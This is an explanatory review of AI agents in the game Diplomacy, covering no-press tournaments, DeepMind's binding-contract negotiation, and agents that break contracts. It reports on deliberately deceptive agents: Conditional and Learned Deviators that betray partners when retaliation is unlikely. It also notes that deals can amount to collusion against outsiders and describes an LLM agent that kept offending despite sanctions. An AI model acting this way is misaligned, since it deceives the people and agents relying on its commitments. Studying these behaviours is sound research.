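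The team tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to human imitation | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

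The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training tied some of the player types to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that, with errors this large, the tournament doesn't show that either version beats the best humans. The contractor running the tournament also ended about 80 of the early games too soon. But both versions clearly outscored DORA, which supports the idea that accounting for human habits matters. That may not fully explain the gap, because one of three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which saw DORA make avoidable blunders even when working alone.

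The same experts judged how well each agent cooperated, and they often disagreed. One called Diplodocus-Low's cooperation "pretty good", another "poor" and the third "good". Each expert saw only seven games per agent, and no two saw the same games, so some disagreement is natural. One expert pointed out that the best-response agent sent friendly signals to every power at once, which made them uninformative because a silent signal has to be selective to convey anything.

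Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, DipLLM, that outperformed Cicero in no-press games with 1.5 percent of the Diplomacy data Cicero used.

### What no-press play separates

A no-press score measures tactics, prediction and silent coordination together, and it gives researchers a tactical baseline. If an agent plays badly without messages, a loss in full-press Diplomacy is weak evidence that it negotiates badly. Later teams built negotiating agents on trained no-press policies and used such policies as exploiters in Welfare Diplomacy.

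However, the score doesn't measure tactics alone. DORA's results show that a strong agent can fail because its partners have different habits, and SearchBot's endgames show that an agent can lose by failing to cooperate even when players can't send messages. A researcher who wants to study tactics without alliances would do better with the France against Austria version, which has only two players.

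No-press games also contain no promises, lies or verbal persuasion to score. A player can support a neighbor for two years and then attack, which may well be deceptive, but the player never said what they would do next, so there is no commitment to compare with the later orders. These games also don't test whether a player can talk a neighbor out of attacking. Goff noted that who gets attacked early in no-press games is largely a matter of luck, whereas conversation gives a player a good deal of control over it.

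Exploitability results from no-press games also may not carry over to games with messages. In a no-press game, an exploiter can only use orders, so it looks for moves that the other policy handles badly. A negotiator can also change what the other player believes before the orders are written. In the Serbia and Greece example, Austria's equilibrium policy limits Turkey to 2/3 on average, whatever Turkey does. But if Turkey says it will attack Greece, and Austria believes this and guards Greece, Turkey can take Serbia and gain 2, three times as much. The loss comes entirely from how Austria responds to messages, since its original policy had no weakness to exploit.

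An agent that ignores all messages can't be fooled this way, but it also loses the benefit of honest offers, such as a plan for who attacks Rumania and who supports. DipNet doesn't read messages, so nobody can talk it into a bad deal, but the two experts still beat it easily without sending any.

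## Binding contracts between agents

In 2022, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave no-press Diplomacy agents, which play without communicating, a way to make deals and measured how much it helped them win. They started with agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained two years earlier. They added only the ability to negotiate, keeping the agents' policy network and the value network that estimates each player's chance of winning fixed. In the first half of the study, the game enforces every deal, so agents must do what they agree to.

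### What a contract restricts

An action here means a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. If $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions open to player $i$ in position $s$, a contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair

$$D = (R_i, R_j), \qquad R_i \subseteq A_i(s), \quad R_j \subseteq A_j(s)$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ contain the actions that each player may still choose next turn. Any other action would violate the contract.

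A contract can forbid orders, require them or do both. In an illustration from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), Red must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony.

It is easy to make a trained policy obey a contract. The agent sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest:

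$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s,a) = \frac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(s,a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i$$

Suppose Austria's policy is to hold in Serbia 50 percent of the time, support Turkey's attack on Rumania 30 percent of the time and attack Bulgaria 20 percent of the time. If a contract forbids the attack on Bulgaria, Austria holds 62.5 percent of the time and supports Turkey 37.5 percent.

### Two ways to reach a deal

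The Mutual Proposal protocol allows only one possible contract between each pair of players, which takes effect if both propose it. Kramár and colleagues used a Peace contract, under which neither player may move a unit into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply center the other owns, or help any other unit to do so.

Peace between Turkey and Austria would protect the Turkish army in Bulgaria from an Austrian attack, but it wouldn't oblige Austria to help Turkey take Rumania. A player can sign several Peace contracts in the same turn and must obey them all. If Austria also made peace with Russia, it couldn't help Turkey take Rumania, because a Russian fleet is there. Each contract makes the player safer from one rival but less useful to others as an ally.

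In the Propose-Choose protocol, each player may first propose one contract to each of the other six. Each player then chooses a single contract from those they proposed or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties choose it. Contracts in this protocol specify every order that both players will give, so they can include a promise of support.

Two players may like each other's proposals but fail to agree because they choose different ones. To reduce this problem, a player can indicate that they would accept either proposal. If both do so but rank the proposals differently, the game picks one at random.

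Under Propose-Choose, each player can have only one contract per turn, so seven players can make at most three contracts, and at least one player is left without one. Players therefore compete for partners. If Turkey offers Austria very little, Austria can choose a contract with Italy instead.

### Deciding whether to offer peace

Under Mutual Proposal, an agent only has to decide whether peace with a particular player would improve its own chances. The algorithm for this is called Restriction Simulation Sampling. For Austria considering peace with Turkey, it works as follows:

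1. Sample several possible next turns, drawing all seven players' orders from their ordinary policies.
2. Use the value network to estimate Austria's chance of winning after each turn, and take the average.
3. Go through the same turns again. Wherever Turkey's or Austria's orders would violate the peace, replace them with new orders from the restricted policy. Leave everything else unchanged.
4. Take the average again, and propose peace if it is higher than before.

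Here is an invented example with four sampled turns:

| Orders without a contract | Austria's chance | Change under peace | Austria's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey attacks Rumania, Austria holds | 0.15 | None | 0.15 |
| Turkey attacks Serbia, Austria holds | 0.08 | Turkey attacks Rumania instead | 0.16 |
| Turkey attacks Rumania, Austria attacks Bulgaria | 0.20 | Austria holds instead | 0.15 |
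| Turkey attacks Serbia, Austria holds | 0.09 | Turkey holds instead | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.13 | | 0.15 |

Austria gives up a good attack in the third turn but avoids two bad ones, so it proposes peace. Turkey makes the same comparison for its own chances. The contract takes effect only if both propose it.

Reusing the sampled turns makes the comparison less noisy. In the first row, nobody's orders violate the peace, so the difference is exactly zero. If Austria had drawn four new turns, changes in the other five players' orders could easily have hidden the contract's effect.

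For simplicity, the algorithm also assumes that nobody else will make a deal. Austria would therefore compare peace with Turkey against no peace at all, even if Turkey was about to sign with Russia as well.

After signing a contract, each agent uses Sampled Best Response to choose its orders from the actions the contract permits, assuming its partners will also comply. Austria's simulations therefore no longer include Turkish attacks on Serbia, so Austria can put its army there to better use.

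### Searching for a full set of orders

Finding a good contract is much harder under Propose-Choose, because a contract can combine any action by one player with any action by the other. Two players with ten units each would have more than $10^{28}$ possible contracts. The algorithm for this protocol, Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, therefore considers only a small selection of them.

**Generating candidates.** Suppose Turkey wants to make an offer to Austria. It samples many actions for itself and many for Austria, keeps the $K$ most promising on each side and considers all $K^2$ combinations. To decide which actions are promising, it adds its own estimated chance of winning to a weighted version of Austria's:

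$$\hat{Q}_T(c) + \beta\, \frac{q_T^0}{q_A^0}\, \hat{Q}_A(c), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $c$ is a candidate action, $\hat{Q}_T$ and $\hat{Q}_A$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning if $c$ is played, and $q_T^0$ and $q_A^0$ are their chances without a deal. A higher $\beta$ favors actions that are good for Austria. The fraction puts the two players' chances on the same scale. If Turkey's chance without a deal is 0.30 and Austria's is 0.10, an extra 0.01 for Austria counts as 0.03 before the weight $\beta$ applies. Without the fraction, a weak player's gains would have little effect on a strong player's choice of action.

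**Scoring the deals.** Turkey then needs a contract that is good for itself and that Austria is likely to choose. It uses the Nash Bargaining Solution, a rule from game theory that selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains:

$$\max_{(d_1, d_2)} \; (d_1 - d_1^0)^+ (d_2 - d_2^0)^+$$

The values $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what the players get from the deal, $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are what they get without it, and the plus signs turn any negative gain into zero.

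Suppose each player has a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal. Under deal A, Austria supports Turkey's attack on Rumania and gets little in return. Under deal B, Turkey also uses a fleet to help Austria elsewhere.

| | Turkey | Austria | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | |
| Deal A | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008 |
| Deal B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 |

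Deal A has the larger total, but Turkey should propose deal B, which has twice the product. Austria would gain almost nothing from deal A and could probably find a better offer.

The Nash Bargaining Solution has several properties that suit this purpose. It never selects a deal if another available one is better for both players. It gives both players the same chance of winning if the available deals treat them symmetrically. Changing the units in which one player's gains are measured also doesn't alter the choice. If Turkey's numbers were all twice as large, both products would double and deal B would still be chosen.

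**Updating the alternatives.** At first, the algorithm calculates the no-deal values by assuming that Turkey and Austria each play their best selfish action. These values are often too low, because a player who turns down one partner can sign with another. Negotiators call the best such option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

Turkey estimates it by simulating the bargaining among all the negotiators. In each round, it finds the highest-scoring deal for every pair. It then moves each player's no-deal value toward what that player could get from someone else, and scores the deals again. The values move only part of the way each time, because otherwise the simulated players might keep switching partners.

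These alternatives can change which deal an agent proposes. Suppose Turkey could get 0.17 by signing with Russia. Its gain from deal B shrinks to 0.01, and the product falls to 0.0004. Its gain from deal A is still 0.05, for a product of 0.0005, so Turkey now proposes deal A. Austria gets a worse offer even though its position hasn't changed. If Austria, rather than Turkey, had an outside offer worth 0.16, deal A would score zero because Austria would do better by refusing it.

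**Choosing a contract.** Once all proposals are in, each agent scores the contracts that involve it, using a score that favors balanced terms. It finds the highest-scoring contract with each partner, then picks the one that gives the agent itself the best chance of winning. If no contract has a positive score, the agent picks the one it most prefers among those that are still better than having no deal with that partner.

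### Negotiators against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues tested the negotiators against silent agents that used the same networks and Sampled Best Response procedure. They played 10,000 games with each number of negotiators from one to six. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with Mutual Proposal.

The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, as expected if it came from their deals. A lone negotiator has no one to make a deal with, so it should do no better than the silent agents.

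These ratios can make the negotiators' gains look larger than they are. If every game has one winner and the 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators, each negotiator wins about 15.6 percent of games and the silent agent wins 6.3 percent, compared with an equal share of 14.3 percent. Most of the ratio reflects how badly the silent agent does when everyone else can cooperate. The effect is far too large to be luck, since the sampling error on a ratio of 2.49 would be about 0.1.

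The results don't show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol in general. The two tests used different types of contract as well as different protocols. Mutual Proposal was tested with Peace contracts, which can't promise support, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that it might do better with another type. The Propose-Choose negotiators also ignored the silent agents when looking for partners, so they didn't have to discover who could negotiate.

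Even so, this result differs sharply from the 2017 and 2018 competitions, where no entrant significantly beat an agent that didn't negotiate. Enforcement can't explain the difference, because Tan and the other 2017 entrants also had binding deals. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's agents were much better at judging what a deal was worth. Agent Madoff gave each province a fixed value, whereas DeepMind's agents simulated the next turn and evaluated the result with a network trained on complete games. They also had better partners, since every negotiator used the same competent algorithm. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

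### Finding deals without needing trust

In Standard Diplomacy, Austria has to consider both how good a deal is and whether Turkey will keep it. Suppose a deal gives Austria a 0.18 chance of winning if Turkey keeps its word and 0.06 if it doesn't. Austria's chance without a deal is 0.14, so it should accept only if it thinks Turkey is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. If Austria refuses, an evaluator can't tell whether it failed to see the value of the deal or didn't trust Turkey. If the contract is binding, Turkey is certain to comply, so a refusal is much stronger evidence that Austria misjudged the deal.

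An earlier DeepMind experiment shows how much trust can matter. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of their chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share the prize. Two players who swap chips can therefore beat the third, but each would like to receive chips without giving any.

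Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon threw away all their chips and ended in three-way ties. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's gifts, that other agent learned to give, showing that it could cooperate with a reliable partner. Binding contracts also led two learning agents to swap chips consistently. Hughes and colleagues write that binding agreements that cover every eventuality "trivialize trust".

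Recent language models have similar trouble when nothing enforces their announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk, which produced unequal payoffs from the first round. A model that is excellent at finding deals could still do badly in such a test because it misread its partner's announcement.

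Evaluators can still measure differences between agents when contracts are binding. When Tewolde and colleagues let language models propose, vote on and accept binding payments, the models achieved about 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 percent without any such mechanism, but some models wrote better contracts than others. In a game about whether to trust a partner with an investment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models. Broken promises didn't cause these differences, because the payments were automatic.

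DeepMind's test similarly isolates the ability to find a useful deal and get another agent to choose it. It doesn't measure whether an agent knows whom to trust, because every partner is equally reliable.

### What these contracts can't express

Every contract has exactly two parties. Suppose Turkey is close to winning, and Austria, Russia and Italy can stop it only if all three attack together. Neither protocol lets Austria promise to attack on condition that both of the others do too. Under Propose-Choose, Austria can't even sign separate contracts with Russia and Italy. SearchBot's worst endgames came from failing to join such a coalition.

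The contracts also last only one turn, so Austria can't give up Rumania this year in exchange for help against Italy next year. The value network can assign a high value to a position with good long-term prospects, but no contract can guarantee what a partner will do later. Hughes and colleagues tested longer contracts in their chip game, where agents had six time steps to keep a promise and were penalized if they failed. Early in training, the agents broke most of their promises and learned that signing led to penalties. They learned to use the contracts only after the researchers made them sign some at random.

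Lasting deals also require agents to plan the order in which they make them, a skill that one-turn contracts barely test. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players make permanent commitments one after another and receive their payoffs only at the end. The benchmark compares several ways of judging a partly completed set of commitments. In competitive games with a balance of gains and losses, judging deals by their immediate payoff improved the total result by 14 points over no negotiation. In games where attractive deals led to large penalties later, it lowered the result by 13 points, while a more cautious method raised it by 12. No method was best in every kind of game. An agent that does well with one-turn contracts may therefore be poor at building an alliance over several years.

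DeepMind's agents don't use language, and each can make only one offer to each partner per turn, so they can't ask questions, explain proposals or make counteroffers. The terms of an agreement are also never in doubt, because the game can check whether an action belongs to the permitted set.

Contracts in ordinary language must be interpreted. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two language models trade colored chips to cross a board, and can negotiate a contract over up to eight turns. In one version, a third model turns their agreement into code, which both players must approve. In a second version, the agreement stays in words, and the third model rereads the whole conversation before each move to decide whether the contract covers that move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts can produce better cooperation than trading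 alone. The second version tests whether agents can write terms that a third party will interpret as they intended, a problem that DeepMind's agents never face.

Perhaps the least realistic feature is how well the negotiators understand each other. They all use the same policy and value networks, so when Turkey estimates what a deal is worth to Austria, it gets nearly the same answer as Austria does, with any difference coming mainly from random sampling. A human playing Austria could exaggerate their other offers to get better terms. The Nash Bargaining Solution depends on knowing both sides' gains, so these agents could do considerably worse with partners who judge positions differently. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this in the comparison with silent agents.

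The networks also come from agents that learned to play without negotiating. Kramár and colleagues mention this as a limitation, because an agent that learned to negotiate and play at the same time might find plans that an agent trained without negotiation would never consider.

### Who pays for a good deal

A deal that is fair to both parties can be very bad for everyone else. In the example above, deal B raises Turkey and Austria's combined chance of winning from 0.28 to 0.36, so the other five players' combined chance falls from 0.72 to 0.64. Russia probably bears most of that loss. The Nash Bargaining Solution leaves the loss out because it is based only on the payoffs of the two players making the deal.

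The same thing happened in the chip game when Hughes and colleagues let two of the three agents sign contracts. Those two consistently shared first place, and the third got nothing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that methods for helping agents cooperate could also help them collude against outsiders.

For this reason, DeepMind's win ratios measure how much negotiators gain at the expense of players who can't negotiate, not how much negotiation benefits all the players. If all seven players could sign contracts, their average win rate would still be one in seven, however good their deals were.

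## Broken contracts and the effect of punishing them

In the second half of their study, Kramár and colleagues stopped enforcing the contracts. Agents negotiated as before, but they could sign a contract and then give orders that violated it, as players can in ordinary Diplomacy. The team measured how much an agent gained by doing this and whether the other agents could make it unprofitable.

Honesty in these experiments means only that an agent keeps the contracts it agrees to. Human players can be dishonest in many more ways, and *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues) studied deception in their conversations. DeepMind's agents can't lie about their other deals or their plans for next year, because the protocols only let them propose and accept contracts. Honesty is also mostly a design choice here. Some agents are programmed to always keep their contracts, while others check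 every turn whether they would gain by breaking one.

An agent keeps a contract by giving permitted orders, even if those orders fail on the board, so bad luck never counts as a breach. This distinction is less clear in other games. In one version of the chip-trading game that Wyse and colleagues use, players make non-binding promises to pay for each other's moves, and the defection rate includes players who couldn't pay because they had run out of chips.

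### Agents that break contracts

Baseline Negotiators, the agents from the first half of the study, keep every contract and assume that their partners will too. Kramár and colleagues tested them against two kinds of Deviator, which negotiate the same way as Baseline Negotiators and differ from them only in how they choose their orders.

A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had never signed a contract. It doesn't plan to cheat, and its orders may happen to comply. It also doesn't use the contract to predict its partner's orders. It still gains from signing, because the partner limits its own orders and relies on the Simple Deviator to do the same.

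A Conditional Deviator cheats more deliberately:

1. It simulates the next turn, assuming that its partners will keep their contracts.
2. It finds the best orders it could give if it ignored its own contracts.
3. It finds the best orders that its contracts allow.
4. It breaks its contracts if the first set of orders gives it a better chance of winning, however small the difference.

Suppose Austria has agreed to support Turkey's attack on Rumania, but estimates that its chance of winning is 0.16 if it helps and 0.19 if it attacks Bulgaria instead. A Conditional Deviator playing Austria would attack Bulgaria. The contract makes this attack safer, because Austria knows from it where the Turkish army will go.

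The team played 10,000 games for each number of deviators from one to six, with Baseline Negotiators in the other seats. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often.

As with the negotiators' win ratios, the meaning of this ratio depends on how many agents of each kind are playing. If every game has one winner and a deviator wins three times as often as an honest player, a lone deviator wins a third of its games and each of the six honest players wins 11 percent. With six deviators, each wins 15.8 percent, barely more than an equal share of 14.3 percent, and the only honest player wins 5.3 percent.

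### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of defensive agent. Both act like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. They don't react when an agent breaks a contract with someone else.

After a player breaks a contract, a Binary Negotiator makes no more proposals to that player and accepts none from them. Bachrach and Kramár call this a mild reaction. The violator can still sign contracts with everyone else.

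A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the violator lose. If player $j$ has broken a contract with player $i$, then $i$ chooses the orders that maximize

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning after the next turn. The number $\alpha$ sets how much $i$ cares about hurting $j$. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent is a Baseline Negotiator, and with a very large $\alpha$ it would ruin its own position to stop $j$ from winning. The team used $\alpha = 1$, which gives both aims equal weight. If several partners have broken contracts, the agent subtracts all of their chances. It continues to keep its own contracts throughout.

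Here is an invented example in which Austria has cheated Turkey, and Turkey has three possible moves:

| Turkey's move | Turkey's chance | Austria's chance | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Rumania | 0.18 | 0.20 | **0.18** | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Attack Serbia | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | **0.03** | −0.09 |
| Send every unit against Austria | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | **−0.03** |

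A Baseline Negotiator playing Turkey would take Rumania. A Sanctioning Agent with $\alpha = 1$ attacks Serbia instead, which lowers its own chance by 0.03 and Austria's by 0.08. The all-out attack would lower Turkey's chance by another 0.10 and Austria's by only another 0.08, so the agent would launch it with $\alpha = 2$ but not with $\alpha = 1$.

Since somebody has to win, the other five players gain whatever chance of winning Turkey and Austria lose. When Turkey punishes Austria by attacking Serbia instead of taking Rumania, the five players' combined chance rises from 0.62 to 0.73.

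The formula also implies that punishment fades when everybody cheats. If all six rivals have broken contracts with Turkey, their chances add up to $1 - V_T$, so Turkey's score with $\alpha = 1$ is

$$V_T - (1 - V_T) = 2V_T - 1$$

The same orders maximize both this and $V_T$, so Turkey chooses as a player with no interest in punishment would.

### How well punishment works

Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and sometimes outperformed them, but the deviators could still do better when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents were a much stronger defense. In games with up to three deviators, and therefore at least four Sanctioning Agents, deviators won much less often than the players they had cheated.

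The number of Sanctioning Agents probably matters because each one punishes only players who cheated it. If a lone deviator cheats six Sanctioning Agents, all six retaliate against it, whereas a single Sanctioning Agent cheated by six deviators has to divide its retaliation among them.

Defensive agents also keep the full benefit of their deals when everyone is honest, because they then play exactly like Baseline Negotiators.

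However, a Conditional Deviator can't learn from punishment. It breaks a contract whenever doing so looks even slightly profitable on the next turn, so it usually makes enemies early and keeps cheating. These games therefore measure how much sanctions hurt a cheater, but they can't show whether sanctions would deter cheating.

### Choosing when to cheat

To test this, Kramár and colleagues built the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until it finds a good moment to break one. Because defensive agents never forgive, it gets only one chance to surprise each partner. It decides using two numbers:

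$$\phi = V_i^{\text{break}} - V_i^{\text{keep}}, \qquad \psi = \min\left(V_j^{\text{break}},\; 1 - V_i^{\text{break}} - V_j^{\text{break}}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the immediate gain from breaking its contracts, and $\psi$ is a rough measure of how much damage retaliation could do. Player $j$ is the contract partner with the best chance of winning after the breach. The first term in $\psi$ is small if even this partner is weak. The second is small if $j$ is the only serious rival left. In that case $j$ already has strong reason to attack, so the breach adds little to the danger.

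On the first turn when $\phi$ is above one threshold and $\psi$ is below another, the Learned Deviator becomes a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 for $\phi$ and 0.12 for $\psi$. Early in a game, Austria could raise its chance of winning from 0.14 to 0.20 by attacking Turkey, which would leave Turkey with 0.16 and the others with 0.64. The gain of 0.06 is above the threshold for $\phi$, but $\psi$ is 0.16, which is too high, so Austria keeps its word. Much later, Austria could go from 0.52 to 0.60 by attacking, which would leave Turkey with 0.30 and everyone else with 0.10. The gain is 0.08 and $\psi$ is 0.10, below its threshold, so Austria attacks.

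The team tried many pairs of thresholds, playing over 40,000 games with each pair. One Learned Deviator always faced six Sanctioning Agents. These are the results for the best thresholds:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
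| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7 percent means the Learned Deviator won about 14.5 percent of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3 percent. The difference may well be luck, because the sampling error on the advantage is about 1.4 percentage points with 40,000 games, and picking the best of many thresholds tends to exaggerate the result. The best possible thresholds can't put the Learned Deviator at a disadvantage, though, because an agent with thresholds too strict to ever be met would never cheat and would play just like its opponents.

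The 53 percent win rate is also weak evidence that breaking contracts helps an agent win. The Learned Deviator breaks contracts when it has a lot to gain and its rivals are too weak to respond, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway.

Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this, since betrayal helps a player most when the victim can no longer respond. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a similar problem in a simpler game, where players negotiate exchanges of resources and then choose how much of each agreement to keep. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, where the strategies are an equilibrium from every position in the game, players don't keep their agreements. The usual argument for such results works backward from the last exchange. Nobody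 can retaliate after it, so both players cheat, and the threat of losing that exchange can't keep them honest in the one before.

### Why keeping contracts doesn't prove honesty

The Learned Deviator kept at least 99.7 percent of its contracts, although it was not designed to be honest. Researchers chose the thresholds with which it won the most games against six Sanctioning Agents. Against six Baseline Negotiators, the same search would probably have chosen much looser thresholds, since Conditional Deviators do very well against opponents that don't punish broken contracts. With those thresholds, the agent would have broken far more contracts, even with the same networks and goal.

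The percentage of contracts kept also weights every contract equally. A player who signs one contract a turn for 100 turns and breaks only the last has kept 99 percent, even if that betrayal wins the game. Many of the other 99 may have been easy to keep because breaking them would have gained the player nothing.

A better test of disposition would look only at turns when cheating was profitable and retaliation was unlikely. An agent that keeps contracts only to avoid retaliation would break most of its contracts on those turns. An evaluator could also let an agent play against Sanctioning Agents, then replace them with Baseline Negotiators and see whether the agent starts to cheat.

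Kramár and colleagues argue that sanctions make the messages between agents almost entirely truthful, and their results support this. This truthfulness may be all that matters to a player deciding whether to rely on a contract, as long as the sanctions remain in place.

### Coordination, vulnerability and deterrence

This design's strength is that all the agents share the same policy and value networks, and each comparison changes only how they negotiate or respond to contracts.

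| Comparison | What differs between the agents | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators against silent agents | Whether they can sign binding contracts | Gains from coordination |
| Deviators against Baseline Negotiators | Whether they keep their contracts | Vulnerability to broken promises |
| Conditional Deviators against defensive agents | How victims respond to a breach | How much of the cheat's gain punishment removes |
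| Learned Deviators with different thresholds | When they break a contract | Deterrence |

Baseline Negotiators are excellent at finding deals, but this skill makes them very vulnerable to any agent that signs a deal and then ignores it.

Deterrence also requires a cheating agent to care about what it loses. The Learned Deviator is tuned to win, and sanctions lower its chance of winning. Language-model agents may have other aims. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of such agents. In one experiment, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a loss. This is one agent with an unusual profile, but it shows that a punishment can fail even if the agent fully understands it.

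### Why sanctioning may not last

Kramár and colleagues also examined what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could change their own behavior. They found that a population of these agents is only near an equilibrium, so an agent can still do slightly better by changing its strategy. It could break a contract at a good moment, as the Learned Deviator does, or stop punishing others when doing so would hurt its own position.

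The second change is tempting because punishment helps bystanders. In the example above, Turkey lost 0.03 by punishing Austria, while the other five players together gained 0.11. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. Game theorists call players who leave the punishing to others second-order free riders. If enough agents stop punishing, breaking contracts becomes worthwhile again, and the agents that never break them are in the same position as before punishment was introduced.

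A long period of honesty wouldn't necessarily prevent this. When nobody breaks a contract, Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators play identically, so agents gain nothing by staying willing to punish. A population could lose this willingness with no visible change in play until an agent broke a contract.

In earlier DeepMind experiments, penalties were also an imperfect substitute for enforcement. In the chip game that Hughes and colleagues studied, agents learned to form alliances when they faced penalties for breaking contracts. But they gave each other fewer chips than agents with binding contracts did, probably because partners still sometimes failed to deliver. The game itself imposed the penalties, so agents didn't even have to give anything up to punish each other.

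Kramár and colleagues suggest several possible solutions but didn't test any of them. Agents could play many games against the same opponents, so that a late betrayal has consequences in the next game. They could also use trust and reputation systems that carry information about past behavior to new partners, or rely on something like a court to remedy broken contracts.

### Comparing the remedies in simpler games

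Tewolde and colleagues tested related ideas on language models in CoopEval. They used four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Public Goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can pay 1 point to give the other player 2. In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before the players split it equally. Six models played in every combination, and each had instructions to maximize its own points. The team compared four mechanisms:

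- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round. One version shows a partner's recent games, and the other also shows the past games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose their action. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else uses it.
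- **Contracts:** Players can agree on automatic payments between them that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposes a design and the players vote on which to use.

All four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an outcome everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium, each mechanism can make that outcome part of an equilibrium. For reputation, the proof requires either the more detailed version of the mechanism or a weaker kind of equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round.

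The proof for repetition uses a threat as unforgiving as a Binary Negotiator's: cooperate until somebody defects, then never cooperate again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating players get 2 points each per round, and two defectors get 1. With an 80 percent chance of another round, permanent cooperation is worth

$$\frac{2}{1-0.8} = 10$$

points on average. A player who defects now gets 3 points, then 1 point in each later round, for a total of

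$$3 + \frac{0.8 \times 1}{1-0.8} = 7$$

Cooperation is therefore better as long as the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. Diplomacy players face a similar situation near the end of a game, when a betrayed partner has less time to retaliate.

The models' results varied much more than the theory suggests. In the table below, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The scores for the two individual games are average payoffs converted to the same scale.

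| Mechanism | Average of four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

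The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points become more common over 1,000 steps. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate these values for reputation. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favored models that cooperated successfully.

Contracts scored highest overall, but their lead over mediation came mostly from the Public Goods game, and mediation did slightly better in one of the other games. Part of the gap was because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often didn't use a mediator even when it would have helped them. Both versions of reputation did worse than repetition in all four games, and giving models more information about past partners lowered the average score.

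These scores apply to particular versions of each mechanism. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns that reputation may have done badly because the models had no way to agree on what counts as good behavior. The voting procedure may explain some of the success of contracts and mediation.

### What carries over to Diplomacy

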